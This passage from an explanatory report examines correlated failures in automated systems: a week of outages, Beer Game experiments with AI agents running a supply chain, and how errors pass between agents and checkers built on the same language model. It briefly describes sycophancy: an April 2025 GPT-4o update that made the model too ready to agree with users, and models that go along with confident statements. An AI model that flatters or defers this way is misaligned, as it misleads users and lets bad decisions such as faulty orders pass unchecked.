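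Investigators also have to consider the AI tools in use at the time, including SMART, which the FAA had recently introduced to give controllers recommendations. Duffy said SMART could not have caused the outage because it has no connection to STARS or ERAM, the main systems controllers use to track aircraft. Engineers can check whether a connection exists, so his argument is stronger than a general assurance that AI was not involved.

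### Comparing outages in different organisations

Engineers can compare the logs from two systems within one organisation, but even then NATS needed more than four hours to find one bad message. Microsoft, JPMorgan and the NSA each keep their logs private, so nobody outside them can compare those logs. Companies have good reasons for this, since logs can reveal customers' data and weaknesses that an attacker could use. A less respectable reason is that a detailed account of a mistake helps anyone who wants to sue.

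Shared suppliers are just as hard to check. A company may know which cloud service it rents but not which components that service depends on. Amazon's outage in October 2025 was easy to recognise as a common-cause failure because many customers lost service at once and Amazon explained why. The November outages happened on different days and looked different to users, so a single broken component is an unlikely cause. It is still possible, because the same defect can stay hidden in two companies until each triggers it. Microsoft's older bug, for example, went unnoticed for three months.

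Outages can also spread through people rather than computers. Amtrak's booking system began to fail shortly before 17:00 on the day of the ground stop and was returning to normal at about 21:00, roughly when flights resumed. Stranded air passengers may have overloaded it, and Amtrak did report higher demand for travel. But FOX 5 DC's *Amtrak booking system returns to normal after outage* (2026) reports that Amtrak also told a customer the problems were related to a system-wide update. If demand was the cause, the FAA's failure spread to a railway that may share no equipment with it, but if the update was the cause, the timing was a coincidence. Amtrak could settle the question by comparing the number of booking requests with the time of the update.

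User reports can also be misleading. On the day of JPMorgan's software bug, customers of Bank of America, US Bank and Wells Fargo also reported problems to Downdetector, a website that counts such complaints. These reports don't necessarily mean that the banks shared a fault, because JPMorgan's bug also delayed payments that other people were sending to accounts there, and a customer whose payment is stuck will probably blame their own bank first.

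### How often chance would produce such a week

Unrelated failures sometimes coincide. Norfolk Southern's storage systems failed on 28 August 2023, the same day that a flight plan shut down NATS's computers. The two faults were unrelated, although in both cases the main system and its backup stopped together.

A short calculation shows how often a cluster as large as November's might arise by chance. Assume that large outages happen independently of each other, at a constant average rate of *m* a week. The chance of exactly *k* outages in a given week is then:

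*m*^*k* × e^(−*m*) ÷ *k*!

Here e is about 2.718, and *k*! means *k* × (*k* − 1) × … × 1. Adding up the chances of zero to six outages and subtracting the total from 1 gives the chance of seven or more. Nobody has published a reliable average for outages of this size, so the rates in this table are invented.

| Average number of large outages a week | Chance of seven or more in a given week | Chance of at least one such week in a year |
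|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 12,000 | 0.4% |
| 2 | 1 in 220 | 21% |
| 3 | 1 in 30 | 83% |

The November cluster would be very hard to attribute to chance if large outages averaged one a week, but if they averaged three, a year without such a week would be surprising. The answer therefore depends almost entirely on what counts as a large outage, and journalists probably changed their standard during the week. After two enormous failures, the national story came to include a half-hour problem at United that affected fewer than 150 flights and trouble signing in to Marriott's website.

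News coverage also counted events with no known computer fault among the outages. On 16 November a hold on the tracks stopped Amtrak trains around Washington. TMZ's *Amtrak Completely Halted in Washington, D.C. by Municipal Order* (2026) reported that a train had hit a person on the line, but still called the stoppage "the latest in a series of outages". IBTimes UK's *Amtrak Halts Service Around Washington, DC, After Local Officials Place Track Hold* found no established link between the accident and the hold.

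By the same formula, if hurried patching had doubled the average from two outages a week to four, the chance of seven or more in a given week would rise from 1 in 220 to about 1 in 9. This week is therefore some evidence that outages had become more frequent. But it is weaker evidence than those odds suggest, because people examined it only after noticing how bad it was, and because a looser definition of a large outage would also raise the count. A fairer test would define a large outage in advance, for example by the number of people affected, and count every case for several months before and after the AI discoveries.

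## AI agents running a simulated supply chain

In a simulation called the Beer Game, some teams of AI agents have run a supply chain at much lower average cost than teams of students. But when researchers reran the game with the same agents and customers, orders and costs often varied widely between runs. All the evidence in this section comes from simulated experiments with AI agents, which show how a supply chain can go wrong even when every computer is working and every stock record is correct.

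### How the Beer Game works

The game dates from the 1960s, and business schools still use it to teach supply chain management. Four players each run one firm in a line. The retailer buys from the wholesaler, the wholesaler from the distributor, and the distributor from the factory. Each week they decide only how many cases of beer to order from the next firm up the line or, at the factory, how many to brew. The players can't talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. In the standard version, customers buy four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week after that.

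In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) replaced the players with AI agents. In their version, an order takes a week to reach the supplier, and the beer takes two more weeks to arrive. A firm pays $0.50 a week for each case in stock and $1 a week for each case it owes a customer. The aim is to minimize the total cost of all four firms.

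Delays make it hard to order the right amount. Suppose the wholesaler is 12 cases short and orders 12 extra. A week later nothing has arrived, so it orders another 12, and it does the same the week after. Eventually 36 extra cases arrive to fill a gap of 12. An order-up-to rule avoids this mistake because it counts the stock already on order. People often give too little weight to goods still on the way. Croson and Donohue (2003), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, traced part of the swings in human players' orders to this habit.

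### Why orders swing more than sales

The usual measure of the bullwhip effect is a ratio:

bullwhip ratio = variance of a firm's orders ÷ variance of customer demand

Variance measures how widely a set of numbers spreads around its average. A ratio above 1 means the firm's orders vary more than its customers' purchases.

The ratio can exceed 1 even if nobody makes a mistake. Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000), in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, studied a firm that follows an order-up-to rule and forecasts demand by averaging recent weeks. If demand in one week is uncorrelated with demand in the next, the ratio has a lower bound:

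bullwhip ratio ≥ 1 + 2*L*/*p* + 2*L*²/*p*²

Here *L* is the lead time, the number of weeks between ordering goods and receiving them, and *p* is the number of weeks in the average. The formula follows from how the firm revises its target. Each week the newest sales figure enters the average and the oldest drops out. The firm replaces what it has just sold and also adjusts its stock to the new forecast:

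order = newest demand + (*L*/*p*) × (newest demand − demand that dropped out)

With a lead time of two weeks and a five-week average, the order is 1.4 times the latest week's demand minus 0.4 times the demand five weeks earlier. If demand rises by ten cases for a single week, the firm orders 14 extra cases at once and four fewer five weeks later. The variance of its orders is 1.4² + 0.4² = 2.12 times the variance of demand. This is a minimum, because orders vary more if the firm also keeps revising its safety margin.

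The next firm up the line sees only these orders and treats them as demand, so its own orders swing even more. After three stages the ratio is at least 2.12³, or about 9.5. If all three firms could see what customers buy, the ratio would grow with their total lead time instead of multiplying at each stage.

| Lead time per stage | Weeks averaged | Minimum ratio, one stage | Three stages, no shared data | Three stages, shared demand data |
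|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 5 | 2.12 | 9.5 | 6.3 |
| 2 weeks | 10 | 1.48 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| 4 weeks | 5 | 3.88 | 58 | 17 |

Sharing demand data therefore reduces the bullwhip effect without removing it. Averaging demand over more weeks also helps, but it makes a firm slower to notice a lasting change, such as the step from four cases to eight in the Beer Game. Real firms also order unevenly because they fill whole trucks, stock up during price promotions, and exaggerate their orders when a supplier is rationing goods.

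### Agents against student teams

Long and colleagues gave each of the four roles to a separate agent and used the same language model for all four agents in a chain. They ran each setup 30 times under identical conditions. For comparison, they used 12 teams of Georgia Tech students, more than 100 people, but excluded one team whose costs reached $208,920. The other 11 teams had an average cost of $3,207 over 20 weeks. Students are a reasonable benchmark because experienced managers did about as well as students in earlier experiments.

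| Model | Average cost as supplied | Lowest average in any setup | Compared with the student average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | $728 | $652 | −80% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | $2,080 | $1,063 | −67% |
| GPT-5 mini | $2,142 | $1,596 | −50% |
| GPT-4o mini | $7,093 | $2,171 | −32% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | $11,743 | Not tested | |

The 80% saving came from agents that had a spending limit and could all see current customer demand. The detailed cost figures label the model as the older Qwen2.5 3B, but the text names Qwen-3 4B, so it is unclear which model produced the saving.

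The student average also makes the agents look better than they were against a typical team. Four of the 11 teams spent between $4,700 and $8,800 each, which pulled the average up, while five spent less than $1,100. The median team spent $1,735. GPT-5 mini as supplied cost a third less than the student average but 23% more than the median team. The best setup cost 62% less than the median team and 6% less than the best student team. The "up to 80%" figure compares the best setup of the best model with the inflated average. The median doesn't reflect how much the worst teams spent, which a company would have to pay, so neither comparison is complete.

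Microsoft's Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1-0528 broke the simulation's basic ordering rules in more than a quarter of cases. In a real warehouse, another program or a person would have to catch and replace each invalid order.

More information did not always help. When every agent could see the current week's customer demand, costs fell by between 7% and 38%, depending on the model. GPT-4o mini's costs fell by 69% when the agents also had five weeks of history and an analysis of how much demand varied, but the newer models did worse with these additions than with the current figure alone. Data on stock and goods in transit helped little and often made the bullwhip effect worse.

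The wording of the instructions also affected costs. Replacing "minimize total costs" with the more specific goal of minimising a weighted average of the costs of stock and late orders cut GPT-4o mini's costs by 44%. Among newer models, average costs fell by 15% for Llama 4 Maverick but rose by 22% for GPT-5 mini and 70% for Qwen. These changes seem too large to call negligible, as Long and colleagues do. A company might easily make such an edit to a working system without expecting it to change any orders.

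### The same game, different orders

A 25-week version of the game, again with 30 runs for each model, showed how much costs varied. The spread in this table is the standard deviation as a share of the average cost.

| Model as supplied | Average cost | Spread between runs | Most expensive run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | $1,585 | 26% | $2,847 |
| GPT-5 mini | $3,927 | 45% | $8,644 |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | $4,026 | 52% | $8,912 |

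The student teams varied even more, with a spread of about 90% in their individual costs in the 20-week game, even without the excluded team. But those teams were different people, whereas the agents were the same in every run. A company can learn that a human planner tends to over-order before holidays, but it can't learn the habits of an agent that orders 8 cases in one run and 20 in another for no visible reason.

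Long and colleagues call the growth of this variation "agent bullwhip". The ordinary bullwhip effect compares different weeks within one game. Agent bullwhip compares the same week across many games with identical demand:

agent bullwhip ratio = variance of a firm's order across runs ÷ variance of its customer's order across runs

A ratio above 1 means the variation grows as orders move up the chain. The variation can also grow over time within one firm, so that the distributor's orders differ more between runs in week 20 than in week 10. A chain can have a large ordinary bullwhip effect and no agent bullwhip, for example if a fixed rule overreacts exactly the same way in every run.

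The Qwen agents' orders showed both kinds of growth. In week 15, the retailer's orders were almost identical across the 30 runs, the wholesaler's varied noticeably, and the distributor's and factory's varied most. The variation also increased over the weeks. An agent that orders a few more cases in one run has more stock three weeks later, which changes the situation it faces when it next decides, and its supplier has a different order to fill. The agents therefore did not become steadier as they played more weeks, even though they could see the results of their earlier decisions.

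To explain this, Long and colleagues split the variance of orders into a part caused by changes in customer demand and a part caused by the agents' own inconsistency. They call the growth of the second part up the chain "decision bullwhip". To isolate it, they held demand at four cases a week throughout the game. Each agent could have done well by ordering about four cases every week, but orders still varied between runs, and again varied more up the chain and later in the game. Better forecasts and shared sales data can't remove this variation, because it doesn't come from demand.

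They also derive a lower bound for a simplified chain. Suppose each agent uses an order-up-to rule but sets its target slightly wrong at random, with an error variance of *σ*². If the errors are equally large at every stage, the variance of orders at stage *k* is at least:

2*σ*² × (1 + Γ + Γ² + … + Γ^(*k*−1))

The 2 appears because a target that is one case too high adds a case to this week's order and removes one from next week's. Γ is the growth per stage, and it depends on how many weeks of demand the target covers and how strongly the forecast reacts to the latest order. For a target of three weeks' demand and a forecast that gives the latest order a weight of 20%, Γ is 2.6. If each agent's target is typically wrong by one case, the orders then vary as follows:

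| Firm | Minimum standard deviation of its orders |
|---|---|
| Retailer | 1.4 cases |
| Wholesaler | 2.7 cases |
| Distributor | 4.6 cases |
| Factory | 7.5 cases |

This cascading failure has no single fault behind it. Each agent makes a small error that might not matter in a shop, but together the errors cause the factory to brew far too much or too little. The model is greatly simplified in that it allows negative orders and treats the agents' errors as independent, although agents built on the same AI model may make the same error at once.

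### Why a hundred votes did not steady the orders

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a common remedy is to ask the same question many times and take the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 and then 100 answers for every order. The orders still varied widely between runs, and many were extreme. Taking the median answer instead gave similar results.

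They conclude that the model has no stable rule for managing stock, so extra samples only repeat its faulty reasoning. This explains the high costs better than it explains the variation between runs, because an agent that made the same mistake every time would produce identical runs. Their simplified chain does not explain the result either, because in it the spread at the factory would fall to a tenth if voting reduced each agent's error to a tenth.

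A likelier explanation is that the votes were often close. Suppose 52 of 100 answers are to order 8 cases and 48 are to order 20. In the next run the split is 49 to 51, so the agent orders 20. From then on the two games have different stock levels, so even a perfectly consistent agent would order differently in each. Voting works much better when most answers cluster around one number than when they are split between two different plans.

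### Spending caps and further training

A guardrail is a fixed limit on what an automated system may do. Long and colleagues used one that capped each agent's spending over the whole game at twice the total customer demand, so an agent that ran short of beer could not keep placing ever larger orders. In the 20-week game, this budget cut average costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick, but by only 3% for Qwen.

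They also trained the Qwen model further with a form of reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to the results of its actions. The training program simulated a batch of games, compared each order with those the same firm placed in the same week of the other games, and made the orders that led to lower costs more likely. One model learned from all four positions in the chain, and each agent then used a copy of it. Demand was random in the training games but followed the standard step from four cases to eight in the test, so the model could not memorise the right orders.

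| Qwen-3 4B, 25 weeks, 30 runs | Average cost | Spread between runs | Most expensive run |
|---|---|---|---|
| As supplied | $1,585 | 26% | $2,847 |
| With a budget cap | About $1,240 | 12% | About $1,570 |
| With shared training | $952 | 13% | $1,353 |

With either remedy, the worst of the 30 runs cost less than the average run had before. After training, no agent ordered as many as 100 cases in any week, even without a cap. Adding the cap to the trained model improved results only slightly.

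The cap reduced Qwen's average cost by 22% in this game, compared with 3% over 20 weeks. That fits the finding that variation grows over time, since a longer game gives extreme orders more time to build up. A short trial could therefore lead a company to underestimate both the risk and the value of a cap.

The cap takes little effort to add and works with models that a company can't retrain, but it was easy to set in the experiment because the researchers knew the total demand in advance, which a real company doesn't. If sales tripled during a heatwave, a cap at twice the expected demand would block orders that the shops needed. The cap also applies to the whole game and doesn't limit any single order, so an agent could in principle use most of it in one week and have too little left later.

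The drawback of training is that it worked only when the firms shared one model. When Long and colleagues trained a separate model for each firm on that firm's own costs, the chain did worse than with no training. They attribute the success of shared training to information about costs across the whole chain. But the best-performing version also scored each agent on its own later costs, so shared training may have worked mainly because one model learned from all four positions. In practice, a brewery, a distributor and a supermarket would have to share data to train a model together. They would then all depend on that model, so a flaw in it could affect every firm at once.

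Thirty runs are also too few to detect rare disasters reliably. If a setup fails badly in one game out of a hundred, there is a 74% chance that 30 runs will include no such failure. The figures for the most expensive run therefore show that the remedies reduce fairly common extremes, but they don't measure how often a trained or capped chain would fail in years of daily ordering.

### Studies that point the other way

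Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, found that AI agents' orders varied less than people's. They ran 32 replications of a 20-week game with random demand, using two DeepSeek and two GPT models. At one of the two universities that supplied human data, the variance of people's orders averaged 8,434, compared with 39 for agents built on DeepSeek-V3, mostly because a few people placed enormous orders. The median variances were 20 for people and 19 for the agents, so a typical person was about as steady as a typical agent.

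This is consistent with the finding of agent bullwhip, because agents can vary less than a mixed group of people and still vary too much for a company that expects the same order from the same data. The steadier orders also still showed the ordinary bullwhip effect, with their variance growing by 74% to 82% along the chain. A simple rule that tracked recent demand produced no statistically significant bullwhip effect in the same study.

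Jiang and colleagues compared DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 with the stronger reasoners DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5. When the stronger models ran all four firms, they ordered more steadily and kept costs lower, but the percentage growth in variance along the chain barely changed. When only one firm above the retailer had a stronger agent, that firm's costs fell but the chain's total cost rose. The agent reasoned more skilfully, but it worked from the same distorted orders and still gave too little weight to goods on the way. A distributor could therefore upgrade its agent and see its own costs fall without learning that it had raised the total cost of the chain.

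The studies disagree about whether sharing stock data helps. In the experiments by Jiang and colleagues, orders varied less when agents could see other firms' stock and unmet orders, but in those by Long and colleagues, such data often did harm. The models, the demand pattern and the way agents received the data all differed, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *AIM-Bench*, found that sharing helped, as Jiang and colleagues had. All five models they tested showed a bullwhip effect without sharing, and in one measurement the ratio for Qwen-2.5-72B fell from 13.8 to 4.5 with it. This ratio uses standard deviations instead of variances, so the equivalent variance ratios are about 190 and 20.

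With shared information, GPT-4o's bullwhip ratio fell almost to zero, apparently because the agents had started to copy their partners' orders. This good score can mislead, because orders that hardly change look stable but will not meet demand if customers start buying more.

*LLMs for Supply Chain Management* (Wang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) found that an agent's attitude to risk could matter even more. The study compared agents that put secure stock first with agents that balanced the cost of stock against the cost of shortages. At the factory, order variance grew 109-fold with the balanced agents and more than 54,000-fold with the cautious ones. If the second figure is relative to customer demand, the factory's orders varied by more than 500 cases, although customers never wanted more than eight a week. Sharing information reduced the growth to 6-fold and 378-fold respectively, but it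 made the retailer's and wholesaler's orders less steady when agents accepted more risk. A shop manager might naturally tell an agent never to run out of stock, and in this simulation that priority produced by far the largest swings.

### From four firms to a real network

The Beer Game leaves out much of what makes real supply chains unstable, including multiple products, variable delivery times, alternative suppliers, promotions and rationing. It also leaves out things that keep real chains stable. Players can't phone the wholesaler to confirm an order for 300 cases, cancel an order or send surplus beer to another town. Some of these omissions make the game more stable than a real chain and others make it less stable, so it can't provide a realistic estimate of the cost of agent bullwhip. It is better evidence that the mechanism exists, because inconsistent decisions, delays and firms that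 react to each other's orders are enough to produce bullwhip.

Beer Game results may not predict how well a model performs on related tasks, so a company that relies on them could choose one of the worst models for its own warehouse. Zhao and colleagues also tested their five models on a single warehouse with random delivery times and on two larger networks. GPT-4.1 had only the third-lowest costs in the Beer Game but the lowest in the other three tests. GPT-4o had the second-lowest costs in the Beer Game but the highest in two of the other tests.

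The choice of models also limits these results. Qwen-3 4B is small enough to run on an ordinary laptop, and none of the results above come from a flagship model released in 2026. Newer models may well order more consistently, as GPT-5 did compared with GPT-4.1. But size did not reliably predict performance in these tests, where a small Qwen model beat GPT-5 mini, and stronger reasoning left the growth along the chain almost unchanged. Newer benchmarks may not show whether newer models are more reliable. *EnterpriseBench* (2026) includes a 25-step Beer Game but scores it by total cost, and averaging those scores can hide occasional bad failures by a model that usually does well.

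Simulations with AI agents are also not a safe substitute for studying people. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) gave language models the same tasks as the human participants in nine experiments, including the Beer Game. The models usually reproduced the main effect but often not the full range of people's decisions, including the extremes. The study included no dedicated reasoning models. Even so, a company that used such agents to predict its human planners' behavior in a crisis might miss the panic buying it most needed to prepare for.

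The setup may also be less realistic than the game itself. A company can have a language model write an ordering rule once, test the rule and then run it as ordinary software, instead of having the model decide every order. The 2026 study *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* explores this approach. It includes a test with one warehouse and ten stores, and compares model-written rules with a carefully tuned order-up-to rule. A fixed rule without random steps gives the same order every time it receives the same data, so it can't produce agent bullwhip, though it can still overreact or contain a mistake.

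A company that wants an agent to place orders could easily check its consistency by giving it the same week's records 30 times and comparing the answers. This would measure the variation at one firm, but not how the variation grows further up the chain, because that depends on how the suppliers' agents respond, and the company can't normally run those.

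## How one error passes through agents built on the same model

An AI agent that receives a wrong figure from another agent may act on it as if it were correct. A company can add a second agent to check the first, but the checker will often miss the same errors if both run on the same language model. The evidence on AI agents here comes from invented examples and from tests of AI models, few of which involve logistics. The supplier outage described later was real, but it began in conventional automation.

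### A chart misread by a factor of ten

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes an invented manufacturer that uses four AI agents to run its supply chain. The forecasting agent reads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as "105K", so its forecast for an important product is ten times too high. The other three agents do their own jobs correctly but use the wrong number. The example contains no checks, so the last column adds a suggested one for each step.

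| Agent | What it does | Check that could have stopped the error |
|---|---|---|
| Demand forecasting | Misreads 10,500 units as 105,000 | Compare the forecast with the sales records behind the chart |
| Procurement | Orders materials for 105,000 units and pays extra for fast delivery | Hold any unusually large order until a person approves it |
| Production planning | Moves workers from other products and books overtime | Compare the plan with the factory's past output |
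| Logistics | Books a fleet of trucks and warehouse space in three states | Compare the bookings with customers' actual orders |

By the time managers notice, the company has committed millions to materials it doesn't need, disrupted its profitable products and signed transport contracts it can't fulfil.

The best time to check is before the procurement agent sends its first order, because until then the error has cost almost nothing. A rule that holds any order more than three times the usual size would be enough, and it needs no AI. If demand really had surged, a manager could release the order in minutes.

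The production agent then receives both the forecast and a confirmation that materials are on the way. The error is now harder to recognise because these look like two separate signs of high demand, even though the materials are coming only because of the forecast.

Information also goes missing between agents. If the procurement agent receives the figure of 105,000 without the chart, it can't find the mistake even if it reads charts perfectly. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) recommends passing on an excerpt from the original source with each result. Adding more procurement agents would not help, because copies of an agent can't correct an error that all of them received from the previous stage (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, *More Agents, More Reliable?*, 2026).

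An accurate message can also mislead. In another of Reid and colleagues' invented examples, an agent that manages a power grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning out of danger but still fragile. The agent that writes public announcements takes this to mean repaired and tells residents to use electricity normally. The surge in demand then causes a second, worse blackout.

The error can also spread to suppliers, who may treat the inflated order as real demand, as in the Beer Game. If the suppliers use their own AI agents, the manufacturer cannot correct those agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) warns that such failures can be beyond the reach of any single organisation's controls.

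### Why a copy makes a poor checker

Suppose the manufacturer adds a second agent to reread the chart. If it runs on the same model, whatever made the first agent overlook the decimal point may well affect the second, because both have the same training. A language model's output varies between runs, so the second agent might still read the chart correctly, but the company can't count on it. Showing the second agent the first one's answer probably makes matters worse, because language models tend to go along with confident statements.

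Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, measured how often two agents fail together. In each task, one agent passed its result to a second, and fixed rules scored both. The main experiment covered 18,000 tasks, a third of which used the same Mistral model for both agents. In that third, both agents failed on 90% of the tasks where at least one did. The share was 79% when the agents used models from different companies.

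These percentages combine two effects. The agents may share a weakness, or the second may fail because the first gave it a bad result. The effect of bad results appears to be strong. The second agent, always the same Mistral model, failed on 37% of tasks when it followed a model that failed on 38%, but on only 6% when it followed xAI's Grok 4.5, which failed on less than 2%. A company might therefore gain more from a better first agent than from a different second one.

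*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) comes closer to isolating shared weaknesses. Three copies of a model each judged the same teammate in the cooperative card game Hanabi. With Anthropic's Claude models, all three copies were wrong at once 4.7 to 18.6 times as often as they would be if their errors were unrelated, and with OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, 3.5 times as often. Part of the excess is probably due to situations that are hard for any player.

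### Three checkers with a common weakness

Suppose three agents check every order and each misses 2% of errors. If their misses are unrelated, the chance that all three miss a given error is 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02, or 8 in a million.

Now suppose that a tenth of each agent's misses have a common cause, such as a kind of chart that the model reads badly. Reliability engineers call this share the beta factor, and Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply it to AI systems that audit other AI systems. The common cause accounts for 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 of all errors, and every checker misses those. The general formula is:

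chance that all miss = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *q*^*k*

Here *c* is the chance of a common-cause miss, *k* is the number of checkers, and *q* is the chance that a checker misses an error for reasons of its own. If *c* is 0.002, *q* has to be about 0.018 for each checker to miss 2% of errors in total. About 2 errors in a thousand then get past all three checkers, some 250 times as many as before.

| Number of checkers | Missed per million errors, unrelated misses | 10% of misses have a common cause | 46% of misses have a common cause |
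|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 2 | 400 | 2,325 | 9,318 |
| 3 | 8 | 2,006 | 9,201 |
| 10 | Almost none | 2,000 | 9,200 |

With a common cause, nearly all the benefit comes from the second checker. Even an unlimited number of copies could not push the misses below *c*. NATS had the same problem with its identical backup, but these checkers share only some of their failures.

Ghanem and Al-Bander derived the 46% figure from a test of nine AI judges that were labelling sentences, not checking orders. It is the highest value consistent with that test. The engineering safety standard IEC 61508 gives a share of roughly 0.5% to 5% for electronic systems with different designs. An engineer who used those values for AI checkers could therefore greatly underestimate how many errors get through.

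### How often different models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest early study of shared mistakes. It used two public collections of multiple-choice answers to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. In the first, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. In the second, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

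Models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies, so a firm that buys the best model from each of two suppliers may get less variety than it expects. Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade others. The graders overrated models weaker than themselves because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given it too.

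Later studies looked at groups of models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to label how pairs of sentences relate. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) covers legal questions, and *SynthAVE* (2026) tested 21 combinations of models and instructions on labels for online shops.

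| Study | How errors coincided | A vote compared with the best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli | All nine models wrong on 51 of 1,000 items; fewer than one expected if errors were unrelated | 72.0% correct, against 71.8% |
| Chen | All 67 models wrong on 17 of 330 problems (5.2%) | Combining models rarely did better |
| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* | Models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time | 84.3% correct with 15 models, against 90.5% |
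| *SynthAVE* | Average correlation of 0.36 between errors | The vote did better |

A standard formula converts such correlations into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Here *n* is the number of models and *r* is the average correlation between their errors, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Kohli's models had a correlation of 0.39, so nine of them were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that above about 2.6. The 21 setups in *SynthAVE* were equivalent to 2.6 independent votes.

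Agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. All nine of Kohli's models agreed on 319 items, and about one in eleven of those unanimous answers was wrong. If the models' errors had been unrelated, a unanimous answer would have been wrong about once in 10,000 items. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* advises organisations to treat unanimous agreement in unfamiliar situations as a possible warning sign.

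Some of the apparent errors may come from the tests rather than the models. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that 37 models had all answered incorrectly and found that some of the agreement came from flaws in the test. Kohli's study treated the label chosen by most of 100 people as correct, which is debatable for ambiguous sentences. Chen's maths problems have clearer answers, but the estimate is based on 17 failures and could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

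These studies also measure different things. In Chen's, all the models failed, but they may have given different wrong answers. If two agents read 10,500 as 105,000 and 1,050, the company knows that something is wrong. Kim and colleagues measured the dangerous case for an ordering system, where both agents give the same wrong answer and no alarm goes off. Multiple-choice tests probably exaggerate how often this happens, because an agent that writes a number has many more ways to be wrong.

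### When the model supplier fails or changes the model

Agents that run on one supplier's model also depend on that supplier's computers. On 11 December 2024, OpenAI's ChatGPT, its video generator Sora, and the service that lets other companies' programs use its models all went down. According to OpenAI's analysis, engineers had installed a new monitoring program across its groups of servers, and it overloaded the software that manages them. The problem had not appeared in an earlier test because it affected only large groups of servers. The engineers identified the cause within minutes, but the overload locked them out of the tools they needed to remove the program.

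| | OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Start of the failure | 15:16 Pacific time on 11 December 2024 |
| Cause found | Within minutes |
| Service restored | 19:38 the same day |
| Backlog cleared | Unknown for customers' programs |

Few logistics companies ran AI agents in 2024, so this outage is better evidence of how a supplier can fail than of how the failure would affect a warehouse. If the invented manufacturer used one supplier for all four agents, an outage would stop forecasting, procurement, production planning and logistics together. That would be a common-cause failure, but at least the staff would notice it. The manufacturer could still place orders if it had kept a simple order-up-to rule that runs on its own computers.

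A change to the model is hard to notice because the agents keep working. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model too ready to agree with users. The results of OpenAI's standard tests before the release had looked good. A similar change in a model that checks orders could make it approve more bad orders at every company that uses it, without causing an error message.

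Reid and colleagues therefore advise companies to retest any agent whose software has changed, including its model. A company can often request a dated version of the model, which the supplier keeps unchanged for a time. The company can then choose when to test the next version, but only until the supplier retires the old one. At that point, all the remaining users have to switch at about the same time.

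### What a mix of models buys

A second supplier is a good defence against an outage if the company has already tested its agents on the second model and the two services do not depend on the same link. Microsoft's outage in November 2026 broke connectors to both OpenAI's and Anthropic's services, so a company that reached both through Microsoft could have lost them at the same time.

Mixing models is less effective against shared errors. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation between errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. By the formula above, three checkers from one family would be worth about 1.5 votes, and three from different families about 1.8. In one of Chen's tests, on a mixture of subjects, the correlation was 0.53 within a family and 0.46 across families, so the gain would be smaller, from about 1.5 votes to 1.6.

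One likely reason is that the models learn from much of the same material. Reid and colleagues list overlapping training data, such as the web archive Common Crawl, along with similar designs and training methods. Buying from more companies does not remove this overlap, and *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that the number of providers may overstate how much a group of models varies. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that using a different model reduced joint failures, but choosing one from a different company had no clear further benefit. They tested only one substitute of each kind in the main experiment, so this is weak evidence about suppliers in general.

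Software written by people also has shared errors. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which people independently wrote 27 versions of a program to the same specification. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their errors were unrelated. Both people and AI models find some cases harder than others, so even training models on separate data would not make their errors fully independent.

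A mix of models also costs more to run and maintain. Three checkers at similar prices cost about three times as much to run as one. Each model needs its own instructions and tests, and the company has to repeat the tests whenever a supplier changes its model. A company with one model avoids much of this work, and its agents behave more predictably. Reid and colleagues mention these advantages of standardising but don't estimate their monetary value, so it is hard to tell at what company size a mix would pay for itself.

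Some mixtures also perform worse than their best member. Tunctürk and colleagues tested a task much like reading the manufacturer's chart, in which models read hazard codes from images of web pages about chemicals. They ran each model ten times on each of nine substances.

| Model | Wrong results |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 90 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 7 of 87 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 90 |
| Majority vote of the three | 1 of 90 |

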